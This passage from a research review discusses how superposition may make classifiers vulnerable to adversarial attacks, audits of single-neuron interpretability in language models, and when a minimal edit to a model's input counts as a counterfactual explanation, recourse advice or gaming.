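Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made more exact predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their simplest task, an input lists the evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to classify the input even when it is too narrow to keep the classes separate.

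Suppose a network must pick the class with the most evidence, given evidence x1 to x4 for four classes, but keeps only the two numbers x1 − x3 and x2 − x4. It uses these as its scores for the first two classes and their negatives as its scores for the other two. For (1, 0.8, 0, 0), the scores are 1, 0.8, −1 and −0.8, so the network correctly picks the first class. If an attacker raises x3, the evidence for an unrelated third class, to 0.25, the first score falls to 0.75 and the network switches to the second class, though x1 is still the largest input. A network with four units could score each class by its own evidence, and an attacker could then change its answer only by also changing the right answer.

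The attack predicted to work best follows the gradient of the margin between the two classes, which here is (−1, 1, 1, −1). The attacks that projected gradient descent found closely matched this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be the same direction, and random directions scored 0). This is a weaker test of superposition than it appears. The network is linear, so the first-order formula is exact, and an attack whose Euclidean size is limited should follow the margin gradient whatever causes the fragility.

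Removing the superposition is a better test. When the network had as many units as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. With a fixed number of units, adding classes steadily lowered accuracy under attack.

They also predicted that attacks would transfer between networks with similar arrangements of features. Training data in which certain classes tend to appear together forces networks into similar arrangements. Across 45 pairs of networks in each condition, 5% of attacks transferred when the classes were independent, 33% when they were linked in pairs, and 98% when a single pattern linked them all.

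They trained vision transformers on real photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. They used only the output layer's weights to predict how an attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car would shift the scores of the eight other classes. The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and actual shifts for successful attacks, and the networks' accuracy on ordinary pictures.

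| Width of the narrow layer relative to the number of classes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, 10 classes | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy, 10 classes | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Correlation, 100 classes | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy, 100 classes | 66.3% | 66.2% | 67.9% | 70.2% |

The correlation falls as the layer widens, as Stevinson and colleagues had predicted. Geometry probably explains part of the fall. With ten classes and a relative width of 0.2, the layer has only two units, so an attack can shift all ten class scores only by changing two numbers. Any attack that moves roughly from "truck" towards "car" will have similar side effects on the other classes. With ten units, an attack can change the scores in many more ways.

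In the right-hand column, where the network has ten units for ten classes, attacks still succeed, but the overlap between classes predicts little about them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. Superposition may still matter in networks without a deliberately narrow layer, because weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, can confine a network's activity to fewer dimensions. When they strengthened this penalty, the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

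On this account, whether a pattern is fragile depends on how the network stores it, whereas for Ilyas and colleagues it depends on the data and on the changes the attacker can make. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to connect the two accounts. Elimadi gave the small reconstruction network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and predicted that robust training would make it drop the weak ones. With robust training, the network dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of rarity tested. With ordinary training, it dropped no features at two of those levels.

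A perfect score is less surprising given the sizes of the features and attacks. The weak features never exceed 0.2, while the attacks had a Euclidean length of about 1, so an attack could easily overwhelm any weak feature. Dropping a feature that small also adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error. The experiment shows that robust training can reduce superposition by discarding fragile features, but image networks may not have such a clear division between strong and weak features.

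### Do single neurons carry one concept?

If networks pack unrelated features together, many neurons should respond to unrelated things, and researchers long thought they did. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mostly mistaken. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main job, and about 7% had two related ones. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

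Some of this evidence also consists of successful predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model used the descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also helped produce new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The paper concedes that some neurons have several unrelated roles. One of its five authors, Owen Lewis, also co-wrote the superposition paper.

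These findings are evidence against the idea that networks mix concepts arbitrarily within neurons, but they don't refute the superposition account of attacks. Features can overlap even if every neuron represents a single concept, because the outputs of many neurons are combined in a space with fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 8B, which chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using a list of 4,096 numbers, so the directions for those tokens can't all be at right angles to one another.

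The neuron studies also mostly describe strong activity on ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers to zero, and its average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models and found that larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Weak activity that hardly matters on ordinary text could still matter under attack, because in the superposition account an attacker lines up many small contributions.

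The more direct challenge comes from InceptionV1, the image network in the activation atlas. Cammarata argues that flaws in its architecture, rather than superposition, explain its messy neurons. DeepFool fooled this same network with very small edits. If Cammarata is right, either something other than superposition makes InceptionV1 fragile, or its features overlap in a way that doesn't show in single neurons.

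Cammarata has also retrained the network with a better architecture, without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are now easy to interpret. Attacking both versions would help show whether mixed neurons are a main cause of the fragility. If they are, fooling the new version should take clearly larger edits. Finding that it is as easy to fool as the old one would mean that interpretable neurons offer little protection.

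## Whether a minimal edit explains a model or only exploits it

Adversarial attacks and counterfactual explanations minimise nearly the same objective, so both methods can produce the same edit. Yet an edit to a loan application seems to explain why the bank refused it, while an edit to a photograph seems only to fool the network. Researchers have explained this difference in several ways.

### Edits as statements about a model's beliefs

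Wachter and colleagues base the case for counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* on a philosophical account of knowledge. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A statement of the form "if q were false, S would not believe p" explains why S believes p.
2. An edit that changes a model's decision supports a statement of this form, with the model as S.
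3. The edit therefore explains the decision.

The first premise doesn't require the belief to be correct. The paper's example is someone who believes a person is more trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief even though star signs are no guide to character.

By this standard, adversarial examples should explain decisions too. Wachter and colleagues accept that they are counterfactuals, but give two reasons why they make poor explanations. Attackers use unsuitable distance measures, which favour small changes to many pixels over larger changes to a few. The edited images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they don't describe a possible world.

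The second reason is hard to reconcile with the first premise. A model returns an output for every list of numbers, including lists that no camera would produce, and a statement about that output can be true even if the picture is unrealistic. Anyone who rules out unrealistic pictures is therefore asking for more than a true statement about the model. The extra requirement comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a statement about what would have happened is true if it holds in the closest possible world. According to Freiesleben, Lewis admitted that the vague notion of closeness was his theory's weakness.

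Better distance measures may not help much either. Freiesleben points out that adversarial pictures often look almost identical to the originals. A measure that matched human judgement would rate them as close, so a search that used it would still find them. Freiesleben leaves the question to experiment, but thinks the problem lies in the network as well as the distance measure, because the network hasn't learned the robust concepts that people use to tell objects apart.

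### Features that mean something to people

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both of these reasons. They answer the complaint about distance with the one-pixel attack by Su and colleagues, in which changing one pixel was usually enough to make a network mistake a picture for at least one other class. Such an edit is visible and changes about as few features as possible, but it doesn't help a person understand the decision. They answer the complaint about impossible pictures by noting that some adversarial images still fool a network after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

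They conclude that an edit explains a model only if the features it changes mean something to people, since "there can be no explanation without semantics". An applicant understands what a higher income is, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to anyone.

The one-pixel attack shows that changing few features isn't enough to make an edit an explanation. The number of features may still matter, and Browne and Swift agree that edits spread over many features make worse explanations. A defender of the distance argument could also reply that counting pixels is a poor measure of distance, because it treats a slight dimming and a change from grey to bright red as equally large. This reply is fair if there is an independent test of a good measure. If a good measure is defined as one that produces explanations, the argument is circular.

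Printed attacks show that the edited pictures are possible, but a possible world can still be very different from ours. A world in which someone has printed a pattern computed to fool this particular network is further from ours than one in which the photographer stood slightly to the left. The more distant world may still be the one that matters to a company that expects attackers.

An edit can exploit a model even when it changes a feature that people understand. In Freiesleben's loan case, the applicant gets the loan by declaring two more pets than she has. Freiesleben also cites attacks on tabular data by Ballet and colleagues, which change features that experts consider irrelevant to the decision. Browne and Swift could accept the pets edit as an explanation, because they count a counterfactual that changes an applicant's race or age as explanatory even if it only gives people a reason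 to disregard the decision. Their argument therefore separates intelligible edits from unintelligible ones, but some intelligible edits are exploits.

For image networks, Browne and Swift suggest looking for meaning in the hidden layers. In their invented example, a network labels a picture "building" because a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps has an activity of 0.32, whereas at 0.87 the label would have been "car". When they wrote in 2020, neurons with such clear meanings seemed the exception. The audits of language models by Cammarata and by Shone and Dunlap suggest that they are common, which makes the proposal more practical now. One would still have to check that some realistic picture could produce the edited activity. Otherwise, edits to neurons could have the same problem as edits that create impossible inputs.

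### The perfect classifier

Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different kinds of thing:

1. Imagine a classifier that gives the right answer for every input that has one.
2. Starting from a picture of a 3, we can still search for the closest input with another label and find, for instance, a 9 that looks much like the 3. The classifier therefore has counterfactuals.
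3. An adversarial example has to be an input that the classifier gets wrong, because otherwise nobody could use it for an attack.
4. This classifier gets nothing wrong, so it has no adversarial examples.
5. Counterfactuals and adversarial examples are therefore not the same.

The argument is valid, and the third premise fits how researchers use the term. But the argument shows only that the two classes differ, and they can still overlap. A real image network often misclassifies the nearest image that it labels differently, so that image is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. Freiesleben accepts this, and describes adversarial examples as a special case of counterfactuals in which the model is wrong and the edit need not be the smallest.

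This account also explains why the same search tends to produce attacks when applied to images and explanations when applied to loan decisions. Training pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, and those from different classes are far apart. The nearest picture that the network labels differently is therefore likely to be unlike the training data, and the network is unreliable on such pictures. Tables have fewer features with simpler relationships, and methods designed for them usually change only a few entries, so the model is more likely to handle the edited record correctly.

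None of this shows that an edit stops explaining the model if the model gets the edited input wrong. In the running example, f(x) = 4·x1 − 3·x2 + 0·x3, suppose x1 is income, x2 is debt and "yes" means a loan. The applicant at (1, 1, 1) gets the loan, while someone just past (0.84, 1.12, 1) doesn't. If that second person would have repaid, the refusal is a mistake and the edit is an adversarial example. If they would have defaulted, the edit is an ordinary counterfactual. Either way, the model would have refused the first applicant with slightly less income and slightly more debt. The mistake affects only what we can infer about the world, since it makes the edit a bad guide to who repays loans.

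The right answer may also be unknown. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Browne and Swift go further, arguing that when an algorithm decides who gets a loan, a job or bail, there is no independent truth for its output to match. Since Freiesleben's definition applies only to inputs with a true label, lending would then have no adversarial examples. Browne and Swift's claim seems too strong for loans, because an applicant may be able to repay whether or not the bank finds out. It is more plausible for hiring, where people disagree about what makes a good employee.

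The pets case doesn't fit the definition neatly either, because the true label depends on the features on the form, even if they don't describe the applicant. Suppose people with that many pets do repay more often, perhaps because they have settled homes. Then "yes" may be the right label for those features, in which case the model hasn't made a mistake. The applicant has still deceived the bank, because the form doesn't describe her. She could do the same with a forged payslip, so deception isn't limited to unimportant features.

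Freiesleben suggests a causal definition that fits the pets case better. Under this definition, an adversarial edit is a small change to features that don't cause the outcome but unjustly influence the prediction. The number of pets is probably such a feature, but confirming this would require a causal model of repayment. Freiesleben acknowledges that a causal model may be the wrong kind of description for pixels.

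Freiesleben's second, lesser difference is how close the edited input must be to the original. A counterfactual must be the closest input with another label, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. If a counterfactual didn't have to be the closest, it could include changes that don't affect the label. In the running example, lowering x1 by 0.3 and raising x3 by 1 turns the "yes" into a "no", which makes x3 look like part of the reason, although its weight is zero.

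Requiring the closest input would exclude the change to x3, but so would a weaker rule that excludes any change the decision doesn't need. Lowering x1 by 0.3 satisfies this rule even though it isn't the smallest edit. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proposes counterfactuals that guarantee a changed prediction and need no distance measure. For models made of many decision trees, finding one takes about as much computation as finding one sufficient or contrastive feature set, whereas finding the closest counterfactual requires an exhaustive search. Closeness therefore seems useful for choosing a counterfactual, but not necessary for every counterfactual explanation.

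### Four demands on an explanation

People disagree partly because they want different things from an explanation. They may want it to be true of the model, to be intelligible, to hold for other inputs, or to guide action. The table compares the pets edit, a one-pixel edit, and the ordinary counterfactual from Freiesleben's loan case on these four criteria.

| Demand | Two more pets | One pixel | Higher salary and one fewer loan |
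|---|---|---|---|
| True of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligible | Yes | The change is visible but has no meaning | Yes |
| Holds for other inputs | Yes, if pets add the same amount to every score | Unknown without tests on other pictures | Yes, if salary and loans count the same for everyone |
| Guides action | Towards a lie, or a pointless purchase | Only for an attacker | Yes, if the bank's model and the applicant's other features stay the same |

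All three edits meet the first demand, because anyone can confirm them by running the model on the edited input. This test shows that the decision would change, but not that the edit is the smallest one or identifies the only reason for the decision. The pets edit and the salary edit would each reverse the same refusal, so a bank that reports only one of them leaves out part of how its model works.

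We learn more about a model from an edit that works on many inputs, but such an edit is also more useful for cheating. If the score is linear and each pet adds 0.5, two more pets add 1 to every applicant's score, which is enough to get a loan for anyone who missed the threshold by less than 1. An edit can also work on many inputs without making sense to people. In the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, a new network learned to classify ordinary pictures by training on faint adversarial patterns.

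White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* that a satisfactory explanation needs both a counterfactual and a causal equation that supports it. In the running example, an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 2 could learn from the counterfactual that raising her income by a little over 0.5 would get her the loan. With the equation, which is more general than a single edit, she would also know that each unit of debt needs 0.75 units of income to balance it, so she could work out what to do if her debt changed.

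However, many people would find an equation harder to follow than a counterfactual, and publishing it would disclose the bank's whole model.

### Counterfactuals far from real cases

A minimal edit may change a model's prediction only because of an accident in how the model generalizes between its training examples. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) worry about a physician whose diagnostic tool gives an explanation that isn't based on any existing medical case. They call an edited input, or counterfactual, justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing the decision boundary.

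Suppose a bank's model has a small pocket of refusals that is surrounded by acceptances and contains nobody from the training data. The nearest counterfactual for an accepted applicant just outside the pocket is inside it. Every path from there to a real refused applicant passes through the region of acceptances, so the counterfactual is unjustified.

To look for such pockets, Laugel and colleagues draw a ball around an input, just large enough to reach the nearest correctly classified training example of the other class. They scatter many points inside the ball, keep those that the model assigns to the other class, and link neighbouring ones into chains. If a chain doesn't reach a training example, they widen the search until the chain reaches one or stops growing.

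They tested random forests on four datasets and a second kind of model on one of them. Between 29% and 81% of test inputs had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. These figures overstate how often an explanation would go wrong, because unjustified points usually made up a small part of the neighbourhood. Their average share ranged from 0.05% for iris flowers to 26.6% for predictions of reoffending.

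Laugel and colleagues then ran three existing counterfactual methods only on inputs in risky neighbourhoods, where this share was at least 25%. The methods can't distinguish justified counterfactuals from unjustified ones, but 63% to 100% of the counterfactuals they returned were justified, depending on the method and dataset. On the reoffending data, the figure was at least 94% for all three methods.

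Testing whether a counterfactual is justified doesn't separate explanations from exploits. A logistic regression model has no unjustified counterfactuals, because each of its two classes occupies a single connected region, so the pets edit would pass the test if a bank used such a model. Laugel and colleagues also mention ongoing experiments suggesting that adversarial examples pass it. But an engineer looking for faults would want to see unjustified counterfactuals, because an isolated pocket is a real part of the model and may need fixing.

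### Improvement and gaming

Acting on an explanation may change a model's prediction without changing the outcome it is meant to predict. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) distinguish acceptance, a favourable decision, from improvement, a favourable change in the real situation. In their example, a hospital admits untested visitors if a model predicts that they are unlikely to have Covid. Taking cough drops reduces a visitor's symptoms and so the predicted risk, but the visitor is just as likely to be infected. They call actions like this gaming. Vaccination lowers both the predicted and the actual risk.

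Their method looks for the action that takes the least effort while making improvement likely enough. They tested it on four simulated datasets with known causal relationships. In the three where gaming was possible and worthwhile, standard counterfactuals almost never led to improvement. In one of these, an employer predicted programming skill partly from activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Standard counterfactuals recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding commits (recorded changes to code), while the new method recommended getting a degree or work experience.

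Improvement can also guarantee a chance of acceptance. Let γ be the probability that an action leads to improvement, and suppose that the model's average score after the action equals γ. The model accepts scores above a threshold t, and η is the probability that it accepts the applicant. Accepted scores are at most 1 and rejected scores at most t, so

γ ≤ η·1 + (1 − η)·t, which gives η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t).

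With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the applicant has at least a 90% chance of acceptance.

The method requires knowledge of causes, which König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup admit is rarely available. It also requires more work from applicants, since a degree takes more effort than a busier GitHub profile. König and colleagues add that gaming a model may be justified if its task is morally questionable.

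They also distinguish acting on a decision from contesting it. Suppose a model denies someone entry to an event because it associates their country of origin with Covid. To contest the decision, that person needs to know that they would have been admitted if they came from a different country, even though they can't change where they come from. By the same reasoning, the pets edit is bad advice but useful evidence for a complaint, because it shows that the bank's model relies on something that probably has no effect on repayment.

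Advice to game a model can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, by König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), studies what happens when the model's owner retrains it on data from applicants who took the advice. Suppose 100 applicants have busy GitHub profiles and 80 of them are qualified. The employer advises 100 rejected applicants, of whom 10 are qualified, to become more active, and all of them do so with a program that makes automatic commits. Of the 200 applicants who now have busy profiles, 90 are qualified, or 45%. If the employer requires at least a 50% chance that an applicant is qualified and looks only at the profile, the retrained model rejects all 200, including the 80 qualified applicants whose profiles were already busy.

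König and colleagues prove that advice remains valid if, once we know a person's new features, knowing which action they took gives no further information about whether they are qualified. The automated commits fail this condition because, among applicants with busy profiles, those who followed the advice are much less likely to be qualified than the others. In König and colleagues' experiments, advice aimed at improvement remained valid in a wide range of settings, while standard counterfactuals often did not.

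Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, calculate how people would respond to a linear score. Suppose that no feature affects another and that the cost of an action is the square of its Euclidean length divided by κ, which measures how readily people act. If the weights are w, the best action is then

a = (κ/2)·w.

People change their features in the direction of the gradient, as would an attacker whose changes are limited in Euclidean distance. In the running example with κ = 0.08, people raise their income by 0.16 and lower their debt by 0.12, which raises their score by 1. If income affects repayment as strongly as the model assumes but debt has no effect, 0.64 of this gain reflects a real improvement in repayment and the other 0.36 comes from gaming.

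Avasarala and colleagues prove that, if people don't respond too strongly to the model and the loss is well behaved, repeated retraining settles on a model that further retraining on people's responses doesn't change. Advice based on that model would remain valid, though some of it might still amount to gaming.

### Recourse and robustness

People might also expect two nearly identical applicants to get nearly identical explanations. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that this expectation can conflict with using explanations to guide action. In their terms, an attribution provides recourse if it points towards a good enough outcome whenever one is within a person's reach, and it is robust if it changes continuously with the input. Under mild conditions on how people value outcomes, there is a continuous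 model for which no attribution method has both properties. The result also applies to counterfactuals, because an edit also assigns a number to each feature.

The score f(x) = x² − 1, used earlier to illustrate DeepFool, shows why. Suppose a score of at least 0 means "yes", so anyone with x between −1 and 1 gets a "no". Suppose also that people can change x by at most 1.5.

1. Someone between −1 and −0.5 can get a "yes" only by lowering x, so the attribution must be negative.
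2. Someone between 0.5 and 1 can get a "yes" only by raising x, so the attribution must be positive.
3. Between −0.5 and 0.5, both directions work. The attribution can have either sign, but it can't be zero, because zero gives no direction.
4. A continuous attribution that is negative at one end and positive at the other must be zero somewhere in between, so no continuous attribution provides recourse for everyone.

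Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast. It scores each picture by the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background. If the two are equal, the user can fix the picture by making the background either darker or lighter. But the gradient is zero, so the plain saliency map is blank. The integrated gradients and SmoothGrad maps are blank too, and when the researchers tested LIME and SHAP on such a picture, neither gave a useful direction.

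The theorem doesn't apply to every model. If the accepted inputs form a convex region, so that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it, each refused applicant has a single nearest accepted point, and that point moves continuously as the applicant's inputs change. The region in the running example is convex. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest listing all the directions that work instead of choosing one, since the set of options can change gradually even where the best option jumps. If a choice is unavoidable, they would give up robustness, because the purpose of recourse is to help the person change the decision.

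For x² − 1, the jump affects more than the applicant at exactly 0, who has two equally close counterfactuals. Applicants at −0.01 and 0.01 are almost identical, but their nearest counterfactuals are in opposite directions. Both counterfactuals are true of the model and would work, so an abrupt change in an explanation doesn't by itself show that the explanation is wrong.

### What the edit leaves unstated

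According to *Counterfactuals Without Worlds*, a 2026 paper that draws on the philosophy of explanation, many counterfactual explanations are under-specified rather than false. An edited list of features shows that the model would return a different label, but people also use it to answer questions about what could have been different, why that would have mattered, and for whom. The paper proposes a "counterfactual contract" that states, among other things, which alternatives are under consideration, what causes what, which actions are permissible, and whether the decision rule will stay the same.

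The pets edit shows why these details matter, because it can support at least three statements:

- "If you had entered two more pets on the form, the model would have accepted you." This is true, and it describes a lie that would have worked.
- "If you had owned two more pets, the model would have accepted you." This could be false, because pets cost money and the applicant's savings might have been lower.
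- "If you get two more pets, the bank will accept you next year." This also depends on whether the bank changes its model in the meantime.

The first statement explains how the model responds to the form, and the same information lets a dishonest applicant exploit the model. The third statement offers advice, which can fail even if the first statement is true. Advice based on the salary edit can fail in the same way. Freiesleben imagines an applicant who takes five years to reach the required salary, by which time the model rejects her because of her age.

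A full contract would be much longer than the one-sentence explanations that Wachter and colleagues had in mind, and the causal part would often be guesswork. Even without causal knowledge, a bank could make clear whether it is describing its model or giving advice.

If the model is at fault, better wording won't be enough. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) changes how the model learns so that its counterfactuals are more realistic and respect limits on which features people can change. The resulting models were also more robust to attacks, which fits Freiesleben's view that adversarial edits are partly the network's fault. But this training wouldn't necessarily remove the pets edit, because owning two more pets is realistic and possible for most people, even if pets have nothing to do with repaying a loan.
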